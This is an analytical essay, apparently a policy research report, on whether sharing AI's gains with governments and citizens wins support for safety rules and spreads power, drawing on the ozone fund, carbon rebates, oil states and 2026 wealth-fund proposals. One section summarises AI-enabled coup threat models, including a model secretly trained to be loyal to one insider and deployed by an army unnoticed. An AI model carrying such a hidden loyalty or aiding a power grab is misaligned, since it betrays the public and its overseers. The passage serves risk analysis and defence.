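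The benefits of nuclear power were also easier to separate from the danger. A household that uses electricity from a reactor learns nothing about how to make a bomb. With AI, the help a user receives may itself be dangerous. A model that can help a hospital's staff find and fix flaws in its software can also help a criminal exploit them. Nuclear exporters could single out enrichment and reprocessing as dangerous, but the abilities of a general-purpose model don't divide as clearly into safe and dangerous ones.

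Dangerous AI capabilities can also spread faster than nuclear weapons did. Israel needed several years to build a bomb even with extensive French help, which gave other governments time to respond, although they did not use it well. A hacking ability that first appears in a closed model can appear in an open one about six months later. But nearly all copies of a model go to people who mean no harm, and many dangerous projects would still require equipment and materials that no model can supply.

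### Measurements that would settle more

The nuclear studies had to rely on nine successful weapons programmes over half a century. Researchers studying AI can run experiments instead, which would remove the selection problem. They could randomly assign volunteers to use only internet search, a monitored model or an open model without safeguards. All the volunteers would attempt harmless tasks that require the same skills as an attack.

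If the monitored group did no better than the search group, while the open-model group did much better, that would be strong evidence that the form of sharing matters. If both AI groups did equally well, the safeguards would add little protection, and the main reason to release a model only through an interface would be the ability to identify and block attackers. If neither AI group beat the search group, the model would probably be safe to release in that field, at least for people with skills similar to the volunteers'.

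Such trials cannot show how many people would attempt real attacks. Researchers could study that using the lag between closed and open models, because a new ability reaches paying customers first and everyone else some months later. If releasing open weights leads to more attacks, attacks using that ability should rise mainly after open models gain it. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison for several abilities with different lags, since attacks can also rise for unrelated reasons.

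Security agencies can improve their records without waiting for those results. When they can tell, they could report whether the attackers in each serious incident used an open model, resold access or an ordinary account. They would also need to count failed attacks, because better defences could otherwise hide a large increase in attempts.

For chips, the best study would compare governments that received them with similar governments that narrowly missed out. Researchers could check whether the recipients later trained more dangerous models, rented computing power to banned customers or lost track of hardware. If these problems were no more common among recipients, and inspectors could still account for nearly all the chips, supervised sharing of computing power would look much more like Miller's power stations than Kroenig's enrichment plants.

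## Do people and governments that gain accept safety rules?

Inspections protect shared technology only in countries that agree to them, and most other safety rules also need someone's consent. Supporters of sharing expect benefits to win this consent, since payments might bring governments into a safety agreement and make citizens more willing to support rules that restrict AI. These two claims need separate evidence because a government can study an offer, bargain over it and refuse to sign until it improves, whereas a citizen may not even notice a payment. Payments have a much better record of winning consent from governments than from citizens.

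### Paying countries to protect the ozone layer

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, but the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people, still stayed out. Both expected to make many more refrigerators, and they wanted the rich countries that had caused most of the damage to pay for the costlier substitutes.

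The members of the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990 and set up the Multilateral Fund. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. By the early 2020s the fund had approved projects worth roughly $4 billion. Donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

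The fund pays "incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. If a refrigerator factory had to stop using CFCs, the fund could pay for new equipment and training, but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. It would not pay to convert production lines installed after July 1995, so nobody could build a CFC line just to collect money for converting it. Under later agreements, the fund released money in instalments as countries met their targets.

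The amended treaty also gave developing countries some protection by making their compliance depend on whether they received the promised money and technology. If donors had stopped paying, recipients would have had grounds to go back to CFCs, which would have harmed the donors as well. Few promises to share AI gains give recipients such a simple remedy.

The Montreal Protocol offered money, but it also restricted trade in CFCs between members and non-members. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions were essential to the treaty's success. China and India had known about the restrictions since 1987 but joined only after the fund existed, which suggests that the money mattered. But the restrictions were also taking effect in those years, so the timing can't fully separate the two causes.

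Joining did not guarantee compliance either. In *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2019), Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to show that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more of the banned chemical in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, although China had taken the fund's money to end production. Emissions fell again after scientists reported the increase. Neighbouring countries could not detect a secret AI training run by measuring the air.

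### What an AI fund would have to pay for

The ozone treaty combined a reward for joining with a penalty for staying out, and some AI proposals do the same. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a plan in which an international organisation would certify countries that meet common safety standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The review cites Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and included enforcement. The review describes benefit sharing and trade as more promising incentives than a joint research project.

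A fund on the Montreal model would also need an estimate of compliance costs. A country with no frontier developer might have to set up a testing agency, hire inspectors for its data centres and wait for some new products. Accountants could estimate most of these costs, and the total might be modest. A proposal like Chips for Peace would most easily attract this kind of country.

China's losses would be far harder to calculate, because they would include whatever military and economic strength its own frontier models might have brought. The ozone fund never faced this problem, because refrigerators still work with substitute chemicals and no government thought its survival depended on CFCs. The nearest substitute for a country's own frontier AI is access to someone else's, which the provider can withdraw.

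Under the Montreal Protocol, the United States and Europe, the main producers of CFCs, agreed in 1987 to cut their own before anyone offered to pay China or India. The Protocol is therefore good evidence that payments can bring the remaining countries into an agreement once its leading members have accepted limits, but it provides little evidence about how to get the leading members to accept them.

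### Pathogen samples in return for vaccines

A government may stop cooperating when the reward is less certain. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia did not expect to be able to get or afford enough of it. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, so the refusal gave Indonesia bargaining power.

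In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a system for sharing pandemic influenza viruses and vaccines. Manufacturers that receive virus samples sign contracts with WHO, and many promise part of their future vaccine production. The system didn't cover coronaviruses, so during the Covid-19 pandemic poorer countries had no comparable claim on the vaccines that richer ones bought first.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other pathogens. Participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. But the assembly left the details of how the exchange would work to an annex, which negotiators were due to present in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex. The United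 States left the negotiations in early 2025.

Late that year, negotiators still disagreed about how tightly to connect the samples to the benefits. Many African and other developing countries wanted users of samples and genetic data to register and sign standard contracts. Several European governments and the drug industry worried that these conditions would slow research.

The two treaties require different amounts of trust in donors. A refrigerator factory gets its new machines while it gives up CFCs, but a country that shares a virus gets its vaccines later, during an emergency, when rich governments want the same doses for their own citizens. Promises of a share in future AI profits, or of access to future models, are closer to the vaccine promise, so governments would have good reason to ask for part of the benefit in advance.

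### Money or a say

Some governments may want more than payment. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that countries outside the AI frontier emphasise control over AI and the ability to build their own AI economies. Benefit sharing could instead tie these countries more closely to the United States or China, much as foreign aid can. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that health agreements have rarely given developing countries the promised benefits of research on their genetic resources.

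The ozone fund offered developing countries a say as well as money. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones, and a decision put to a vote needs a majority of each group. Developing countries had not wanted the World Bank to control the money, because votes there depend largely on financial contributions. So even the best example of paying countries to join an agreement does not show that money alone would have persuaded them.

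Influence over a fund gives countries much less power than influence over AI itself would. They could share control of the budget, and perhaps help write the safety standards they have to follow, without getting a vote on whether an American company releases a model. This might satisfy a government that mainly wants to avoid depending on one donor, but it would do less for one that fears the military use of AI.

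Countries also differ in what they can demand. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could bargain for access to frontier models and for the means to build them, because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. A small, poor country has little of this leverage and might reasonably prefer reliable electricity and cheap access to models over a seat on a committee. A single package for all countries not at the AI frontier would probably suit few of them.

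### Carbon taxes that pay people back

For citizens, the closest precedent is a carbon tax that returns its revenue to the public in equal payments. The tax makes fuel more expensive, but many households gain money overall because they use less fuel than average. If people supported costly rules whenever they gained money from them, these taxes should be popular.

Canada introduced a charge of C$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2019 in provinces without an adequate system of their own. The government returned about 90% of the money to households and said that about eight in ten got back more than they paid. By 2024 the charge had reached C$80 per tonne, or about 17.6 cents per litre of petrol, and a family of four in Ontario received C$1,120 a year. Switzerland has taxed heating fuels since 2008 and returns much of the revenue as a discount on health insurance, usually worth less than 100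 francs per person a year.

Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) studied carbon tax rebates in Canada and Switzerland in *Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing*. They surveyed a panel of Canadians five times, before, during and after the policy was introduced, and ran a large survey in Switzerland. Many people did not know about the rebates or greatly underestimated them. The researchers then told a random group of respondents how much they really received. This raised support for carbon pricing modestly in Switzerland, but may have reduced it in Canada, especially among Conservative voters.

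Party loyalty shaped people's beliefs about the rebate more than their actual gains did. This is strong evidence against the idea that citizens will work out that they benefit and then support the rule. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a much larger payment, because both schemes were small when researchers studied them.

Canada's later experience makes larger rebates look less promising as a way to win support. The rebate had grown severalfold by 2024, yet opposition to the carbon charge was central to Conservative politics. In March 2025, shortly before an election, the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer charge with effect from 1 April. He kept the carbon price for large industrial companies, whose costs consumers see less directly. Inflation and the charge's rising rate also hurt the policy, and nobody knows how long it would have survived without a rebate.

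Evidence from France suggests that people are more likely to accept a policy if they believe they will gain money from it. Douenne and Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, surveyed about 3,000 people in early 2019 on a carbon tax with equal payments to every adult. About 70% of households would have gained, but only 14% of respondents expected to. People who came to believe that they would gain were much more likely to accept the tax, but most respondents who were told they would gain distrusted that information.

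### Why people don't notice or credit a payment

Drivers saw the price of petrol every time they filled up, but Canada's rebate arrived once a year in a tax refund until 2022, when it became quarterly. Its first name, the Climate Action Incentive Payment, didn't mention a rebate or carbon, and banks often labelled the deposits unclearly. The Swiss discount is even easier to miss because it appears inside an insurance bill.

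People also fail to recognise much larger benefits. In a 2008 survey that the political scientist Suzanne Mettler discusses in *The Submerged State* (2011), 60% of people who had claimed the US mortgage interest tax deduction said they had never used a government social programme. People could just as easily overlook an AI fund that reinvested its profits or slightly lowered everyone's taxes.

Even people who notice a payment may not connect it to the safety rule. With a carbon tax, one law creates both the cost and the rebate. An AI dividend would come from companies' profits, while the rule might come from a regulator that limits those profits. Recipients could easily credit the companies for the money and blame the regulator for making the payments smaller.

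Distrust makes this harder. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports answers from 1,041 people in 64 countries. The respondents were all online and mostly young, so they do not represent the world's population. Their most common worry about an AI wealth fund was corruption, which 49% mentioned, and 56% distrusted their own government. For their communities, 57% wanted free public services and 10% wanted cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose direct cash payments to people. They may want good public services but doubt that governments would provide them.

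### Compensation for workers hurt by trade

In 1962 the United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance to help workers who lost their jobs to imports. It paid for retraining and longer unemployment benefits, partly so that Congress and unions would accept lower tariffs. The bargain resembles proposals to compensate workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Government assistance for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition seems to have had some political effect. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) compared local job losses with changes in the president's share of the vote. Jobs lost to foreign competition reduced the incumbent's support more than jobs lost for other reasons. Between 2000 and 2004, however, this loss was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for assistance. Those places may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the view that compensation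 reduces anger when it reaches people who know why they are getting it.

Government aid replaced little of the income that American regions lost to growing competition from Chinese imports. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) found that for each additional $1,000 of imports per worker, household wage income fell by about $549 a year per adult. Total government transfers rose by about $58 per person, of which 23 cents was trade assistance.

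Vandenbroeck sees a domestic version of the commitment problem here, because those who gain from a trade deal or a new technology have much less reason to pay the compensation they promised once the change is hard to reverse. Congress let the authorization for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022, and the programme stopped accepting new groups of workers.

Carbon rebates were meant to win support for a restriction by compensating people for it, as payments for accepting AI safety rules would be, whereas trade assistance was meant to compensate people for rapid economic change so that they would let it continue. If Margalit's result carries over to AI, paying displaced workers would make them more tolerant of fast development, but not necessarily more supportive of limits on it.

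### Polls on sharing AI companies' stock

Giving the public a stake in AI companies is popular. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. Half of them, 849 people, read that a senator had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock "to a fund owned by the American public". Of these, 69% supported the proposal, though only 21% strongly supported it.

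The other 841 people read the same description with its sponsor, Bernie Sanders, named. His bill would impose a one-time tax payable in stock, according to *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026). In this group, 64% supported the transfer. The five-point difference between the two groups could be chance, given their size. Even with Sanders's name attached, 48% of Republicans supported the transfer (Verasight, 2026).

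Respondents could not answer "not sure." This probably inflated support, since about a third chose that answer on other questions in the survey that allowed it.

Other survey formats give different impressions. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), about 1,000 adults could choose any number of policies from a list. They chose a tax on AI companies to fund a dividend most often, but only 39.9% selected it. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that cash from a tax on AI profits was the most popular way to share the wealth in nearly every group, though the youngest adults leaned towards ownership.

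CSAIP, a group that campaigns for wider sharing of AI's gains, surveyed 56,000 Americans about 79 economic policies and showed them short arguments for and against each one. Afterwards, 61 of the policies still had more supporters than opponents (*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*, 2026). Retraining and other help for workers were clearly more popular than taxes or public ownership.

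A fund that sounds attractive as public property could also lose support once opponents describe it as government ownership. In August 2025, Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that only 23% of voters thought it appropriate for the government to take significant ownership of a private company. A day later, The Washington Times (2025) reported on another poll whose sponsors saw "clear and bipartisan" support for the administration's recent deal with the chipmaker Intel. Neither poll was about AI wealth.

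All these polls measure whether people like sharing, but not whether sharing makes them like safety rules. Verasight's June survey gives a reason to expect only a small effect, because the rules were already more popular than the stock transfer. Before anyone mentioned stock, 89% supported making companies publish safety test results, 89% supported outside reviews before release, and 81% supported letting the federal government block a dangerous system.

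However, those questions didn't mention any drawbacks. Support might be much lower for a rule that delayed a useful medical model by a year or reduced the value of pension funds. If payments affect support at all, they would probably do so for rules like these.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether receiving a share of AI's gains changes support for AI safety rules, though a few studies have examined similar questions.

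*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of imaginary policies whose features varied at random, to measure how much each feature affected the choice. People preferred policies that put safety before innovation by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of public over private control or of international over national rules.

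None of the features concerned who gets the money, but the national results are still useful for an agreement between states. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance, and modest in India. People in Brazil, India and South Africa favoured international rules. Support for such rules was weaker in the two countries whose governments matter most to a frontier agreement, as Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

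*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is an experiment registered in June, with 1,500 planned participants. Some would read that the owners of businesses, software and data centres may gain most from AI, and that most of these owners are wealthy. But participants would answer the questions about AI regulation before reading this, so it cannot affect those answers. The text also describes concentrated gains without offering anyone a share.

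In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) used a survey experiment to study whether self-interest and concern for society shape people's views on regulation. They were interested in workers who might want protection from AI. A generous payment might weaken a worker's support for rules that protect their job, or the worker might still want the job and continue to support the rules.

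### Paying for tolerance

People who receive a share of AI profits could become less willing to restrict AI, since safety rules may reduce their dividends. Companies might also offer shares to avoid regulation. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that a public fund may mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. A government that both regulates a company and profits from it also has a conflict of interest. President Trump has supported the idea of "giving back something to the public", and his administration already holds stakes in Intel and several other companies.

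OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. The proposal could be sincere and still serve the company's interests. Many Americans would be suspicious of it. In Verasight's June survey, 43% thought AI companies design their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought companies design them mainly to protect the public.

Some survey evidence fits this hypothesis. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 83% of Americans with very negative views of AI thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those with very positive views, a group of only 84 people. People who like AI may want fewer rules because they benefit from it, or they may see little danger in it, which would explain both views.

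*What governs attitudes towards AI* reports that, in a survey of 3,524 American adults, perceived benefits were associated with people's attitudes to using AI but not with their attitudes to governing it. If that is right, a dividend might make people friendlier to AI without changing their support for safety rules. However, the evidence is correlational, and a perceived benefit such as convenience is different from a cash payment.

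The best experiment on how owning shares affects politics is about support for peace, not AI. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. The participants became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process and more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

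This shows that even a small, temporary stake can change votes, but not whether a stake in AI would make people more or less supportive of safety rules. Shareholders who learned to see war as bad for the economy might also learn to see an AI catastrophe that way. But they would more often see a delayed product or a new regulation lower the share price, and they would get no such feedback from a catastrophe until it happened. The danger that owning shares makes people tolerate a risk therefore seems greater when the risk is rare and severe.

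Offering people money can also make them less willing to accept a risk. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository nearby. About 51% said yes. When the researchers also offered yearly compensation, acceptance fell to about 25%, and a higher offer changed almost nobody's mind. Some residents were apparently willing to accept the repository out of duty but not for money. People might react the same way if an AI company offered them a dividend just before a vote on safety rules.

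People who want influence over AI may be especially likely to feel bought by a payment, since it wouldn't give them more say. In May 2026, 78% of Americans felt that they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI, according to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026).

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test both hypotheses at once by asking people about a safety rule that has a drawback. Everyone would read that the rule delays the most capable new AI models by a year so that independent laboratories can test them, and that this will also delay some useful products. Each person would then see one of five versions, chosen at random.

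| Group | What comes with the rule | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The baseline |
| 2 | $1,000 a year from a fixed fund, with or without the rule | Does feeling better off change support? |
| 3 | $1,000 a year only while the rule is in force | Can a payment buy support for the rule? |
| 4 | Shares that pay about $1,000 a year, but less if the rule slows the industry | Does a stake in profits buy tolerance? |
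| 5 | No money, but a citizens' panel that can change the rule | Does a say work better than a payment? |

Each group would need roughly 1,570 people, or about 7,850 in total, for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference from a baseline of about 50%. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey was almost twice that size. If support rose in group 3 and fell in group 4, the form of the payment would matter more than its amount. If support hardly changed in any of the paid groups, advocates of sharing could no longer rely on sharing to win public consent.

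A survey would still tell people about the payment and the rule together, which Canadians' experience suggests is unrealistic. A second study should therefore pay a random group of people for a year and ask about safety rules several months later, in a questionnaire that doesn't mention the money. Some of those paid could also get a clear monthly notice of where the money came from. If the payment increased support for the rules only in the survey, it would be of little use in politics.

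Nobody can assign governments to groups in this way, but an agreement could copy the order of events in the ozone negotiations more carefully. Its founders could open membership with the safety rules and trade penalties already in force, then add a fund two years later. If the penalties stayed the same and several reluctant governments joined soon after the money became available, it would be hard to argue that they had joined only because of the penalties. Giving recipients votes on the fund's committee at a third date would help show whether they had been waiting for money or for votes.

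## Does spreading income also spread power?

Supporters of sharing also expect it to protect people against a small group that wants to rule them permanently, since people with money of their own are better able to resist. But the money would give little protection if that group could cut it off.

### Rulers have needed many people to cooperate

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a few people seize power even in an established democracy. In the past, anyone who tried this needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

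Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI systems do most of the work and the order needs only two people, the chance that both obey is 81%. Real soldiers watch what their colleagues do, so they may all refuse or all obey out of fear, but an order that needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

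Davidson and colleagues worry that a head of government or a chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone inside an AI company might also secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and an army might deploy it without noticing that loyalty. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it for hacking, planning and weapons design while everyone else had only weaker systems.

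Cash payments would do nothing about a hidden loyalty in a model, and little about the other two dangers. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for hidden loyalties and training them to refuse to help with a coup. They also want developers to give several independent bodies access to powerful capabilities, so that no single office has sole access. This would share access, but only with selected institutions.

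A coup of this kind would be a catastrophe mainly because it might be permanent. Mutinies and general strikes have ended many dictatorships, but AI systems loyal to the dictator would not mutiny or strike. This is still a forecast, since no government can yet run an army or a civil service without people.

### Why elites gave away votes

British governments extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although the richer men who already had it could expect the new voters to want higher taxes. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain this as a way for the elite to make a promise of continued redistribution believable. Poor citizens could threaten a revolution only occasionally, for example in a bad economic year. The elite could buy them off at that moment, but everyone knew the payments might stop once the danger had passed.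 The vote let citizens set taxes themselves in later years, when they could no longer revolt.

A simplified version of their model shows how much the vote could be worth. Suppose the elite promises each citizen $1,000 a year, and citizens value each year's payment 5% less than the one before. If the payments are certain to continue forever, the promise is worth $20,000. If the elite pays only when it faces a threat, and threats come one year in ten on average, a promise made during a threat is worth $2,900. If citizens expect never to pose a threat again, it is worth $1,000, because they expect only the first payment.

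By the same reasoning, a constant threat can make payments credible without votes. If threats come every second year, the promise is worth $10,500. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance well before it became a full democracy.

Historians and economists have other explanations for why elites extended the vote. *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004) argues that many members of the elite gained from reform, because politicians with a large electorate could no longer win by doing favours for a few voters and had to offer public services such as clean water. But *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) found that English constituencies close to the farm workers' riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of reform, which supports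 the theory that the threat of revolution led to reform.

Both explanations may be partly right, and AI could weaken the pressure for democracy under either. A government with automated police would have less to fear from a riot. Factory owners who no longer needed workers would have less reason to care whether those workers had clean water.

### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. The more a country relied on oil exports, the less democratic it tended to be, after allowing for differences in income and religion. Ross suggested that such governments can keep taxes low and spend freely, which reduces citizens' demand for a say in government, and that they can afford large security forces.

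Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the claim that oil fuels authoritarianism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They pointed out that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, so they followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their oil income grew.

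Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that, until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. When governments took control of their oil industries, the money went to the state. Andersen and Ross found that, after this change, countries with more oil were less likely to move from dictatorship to democracy.

The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Norway was already a democracy with a strong tax system when it found oil, and it has remained one. If AI income works like oil income, it may be most dangerous in countries whose citizens already have little power.

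Kuwait shows that a state can share income widely without sharing much power. Its citizens pay no income tax and receive free healthcare, subsidised fuel and, in many cases, government jobs. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens kept these benefits but lost their main legal means of defending them.

### The intelligence curse

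Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior staff, until AI does most of the valuable work. Governments and companies would then get their income from AI, as some states get theirs from oil, and would have less reason to pay for people's education and health or to protect their freedom.

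*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money. Its main concern is that if society runs on machines, people in general may lose the influence that comes from being needed, and those already powerful may become impossible to remove. This concern is wider than inequality between rich and poor people.

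Drago and Laine do not think higher payments would be enough. They want technology that prevents catastrophes without putting one authority in charge, AI tools that help ordinary people stay economically useful, and stronger democratic institutions. Widespread use of AI matters in this plan because it gives people bargaining power.

The comparison with oil is limited because oil producers can sell to foreign buyers, whereas an AI company that put most people out of work might also lose many of its customers. The company might then benefit from payments to the public. However, companies and governments could still buy from each other, and an economy that mostly built data centres, robots and weapons would not need many consumers.

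In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that this pessimism may go too far. Almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, including disabled people and especially the elderly. The rich also have a reason to keep paying taxes. A rich person who cheats faces a legal system that other rich people fund, and they keep funding it partly because it would punish them too if they stopped.

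Pensioners are a poor example of people without power, though. They vote in large numbers, and many younger voters support pensions because they expect to need them. Pension payments also come from economies that still depend on workers, who could strike. Trammell and Ho show that transfers to people who don't work can last for generations in a democracy. It is much less certain that such transfers would last if nobody's work mattered.

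### What makes a payment hard to stop

A payment gives people little power if the payer can stop it without consequences. Suppose a family gets half its income from a fund controlled by one company. The family can spend the money on anything, including a campaign against the company. But if the company's directors can end the payments next month, the family has a strong reason to stay quiet.

Votes help if the family and its neighbours can replace the people who stopped the payments. Property rights help if a court can order the fund to pay, or if the family owns the shares outright. Bargaining strength helps if the family can withhold something the payer needs, such as labour. These protections depend on each other, because a court order helps little if the government ignores it and nobody can make the government obey.

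A government can cut the income it shares even in a stable democracy, as Alaska's did in 2016. A fund built from the state's oil revenue has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the money in the fund but doesn't guarantee the dividend. With oil revenue falling, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money that year, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022 per person. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the governor could do this, because the dividend depended on yearly spending decisions.

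Walker abandoned his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger dividends. Alaskans therefore had real power over the officials who controlled the money, although they never got the missing half of the 2016 payment. Elections have not made the dividend reliable either, and it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

### Who would own, vote and cancel

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control over capital they give people. Philanthropy gives the least. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, comes next because citizens can at least vote for the government that pays it. A sovereign wealth fund ranks higher because the state can also influence companies as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever they operate. Universal basic capital goes further by giving people shares of their own.

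Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme case in which each citizen owns valuable equipment, such as robots, and can switch it off, much as workers withhold their labour in a strike. They warn of "immense risks" if someone designed such a system badly, and they use it mainly to show how far control could go.

The table applies the same idea to proposals from 2026.

| Proposal | Who would own the shares? | Who would vote them? | Who could stop the benefits? |
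|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders's bill | A federal trust fund | A commission of seven | Congress |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, through a company it owns | Probably nobody | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A public fund | Not settled | Depends on the law that creates it |
| AI shares in children's investment accounts | Each child | Probably fund managers | Congress could end new deposits, but taking back existing ones would be harder |

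Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from advanced AI, AI data centres, the chips and other equipment used in them, or robots. Each company would issue new shares until the government held half of it. It would also have to give the government half of any shares it issued later, so that it could not dilute the public's stake. A company with other lines of business, such as search, would have to separate its AI business first.

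Under the bill, the government would receive half of every class of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes a special class that elects a majority of the board and belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The bill would apparently give the government half of that class and half of the founders' special voting power. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could usually block a shareholder decision but could not pass one alone.

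Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund's value each year would give every American more than $1,000. The payout is much less secure than the votes, because the bill allows Congress to spend that amount but doesn't require it to. The payment would depend on yearly decisions, as it does in Alaska.

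The bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Paying out 5% of a $7 trillion fund would take $350 billion a year. If that money had to come from dividends, the companies would need to pay about $700 billion a year in total, since other shareholders would get half. Many young AI companies pay no dividends because they spend their money on growth. The first cheques could therefore be much smaller than $1,000, unless the commission pressed companies to pay out more and build less.

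Anthropic's fund gives outsiders no such influence. The company has said it might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and that the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary, so the fund's 5% would probably carry no votes.

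Payments from the fund would depend on the people who control Anthropic. According to Zinner, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders can use their special share to decide the other three seats. Existing trustees choose new trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These arrangements divide power within the company, which may make a sudden change of plan less likely, but they give the fund's recipients no say.

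As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so someone hoping for a payment from the fund could not. Irrevocably transferring the shares to an independent trust, with named recipients who could sue, would give outsiders much more power at no extra cost to Anthropic.

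OpenAI's proposal is closer to public ownership. The findings in Sanders's bill quote the company's idea for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people with no investments. A stake could mean a share that citizens own and vote, or just a payment from a fund run by officials, which would spread much less power. The findings also quote Anthropic's support for a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior" as well as distribute wealth, which implies that the fund would be an active shareholder.

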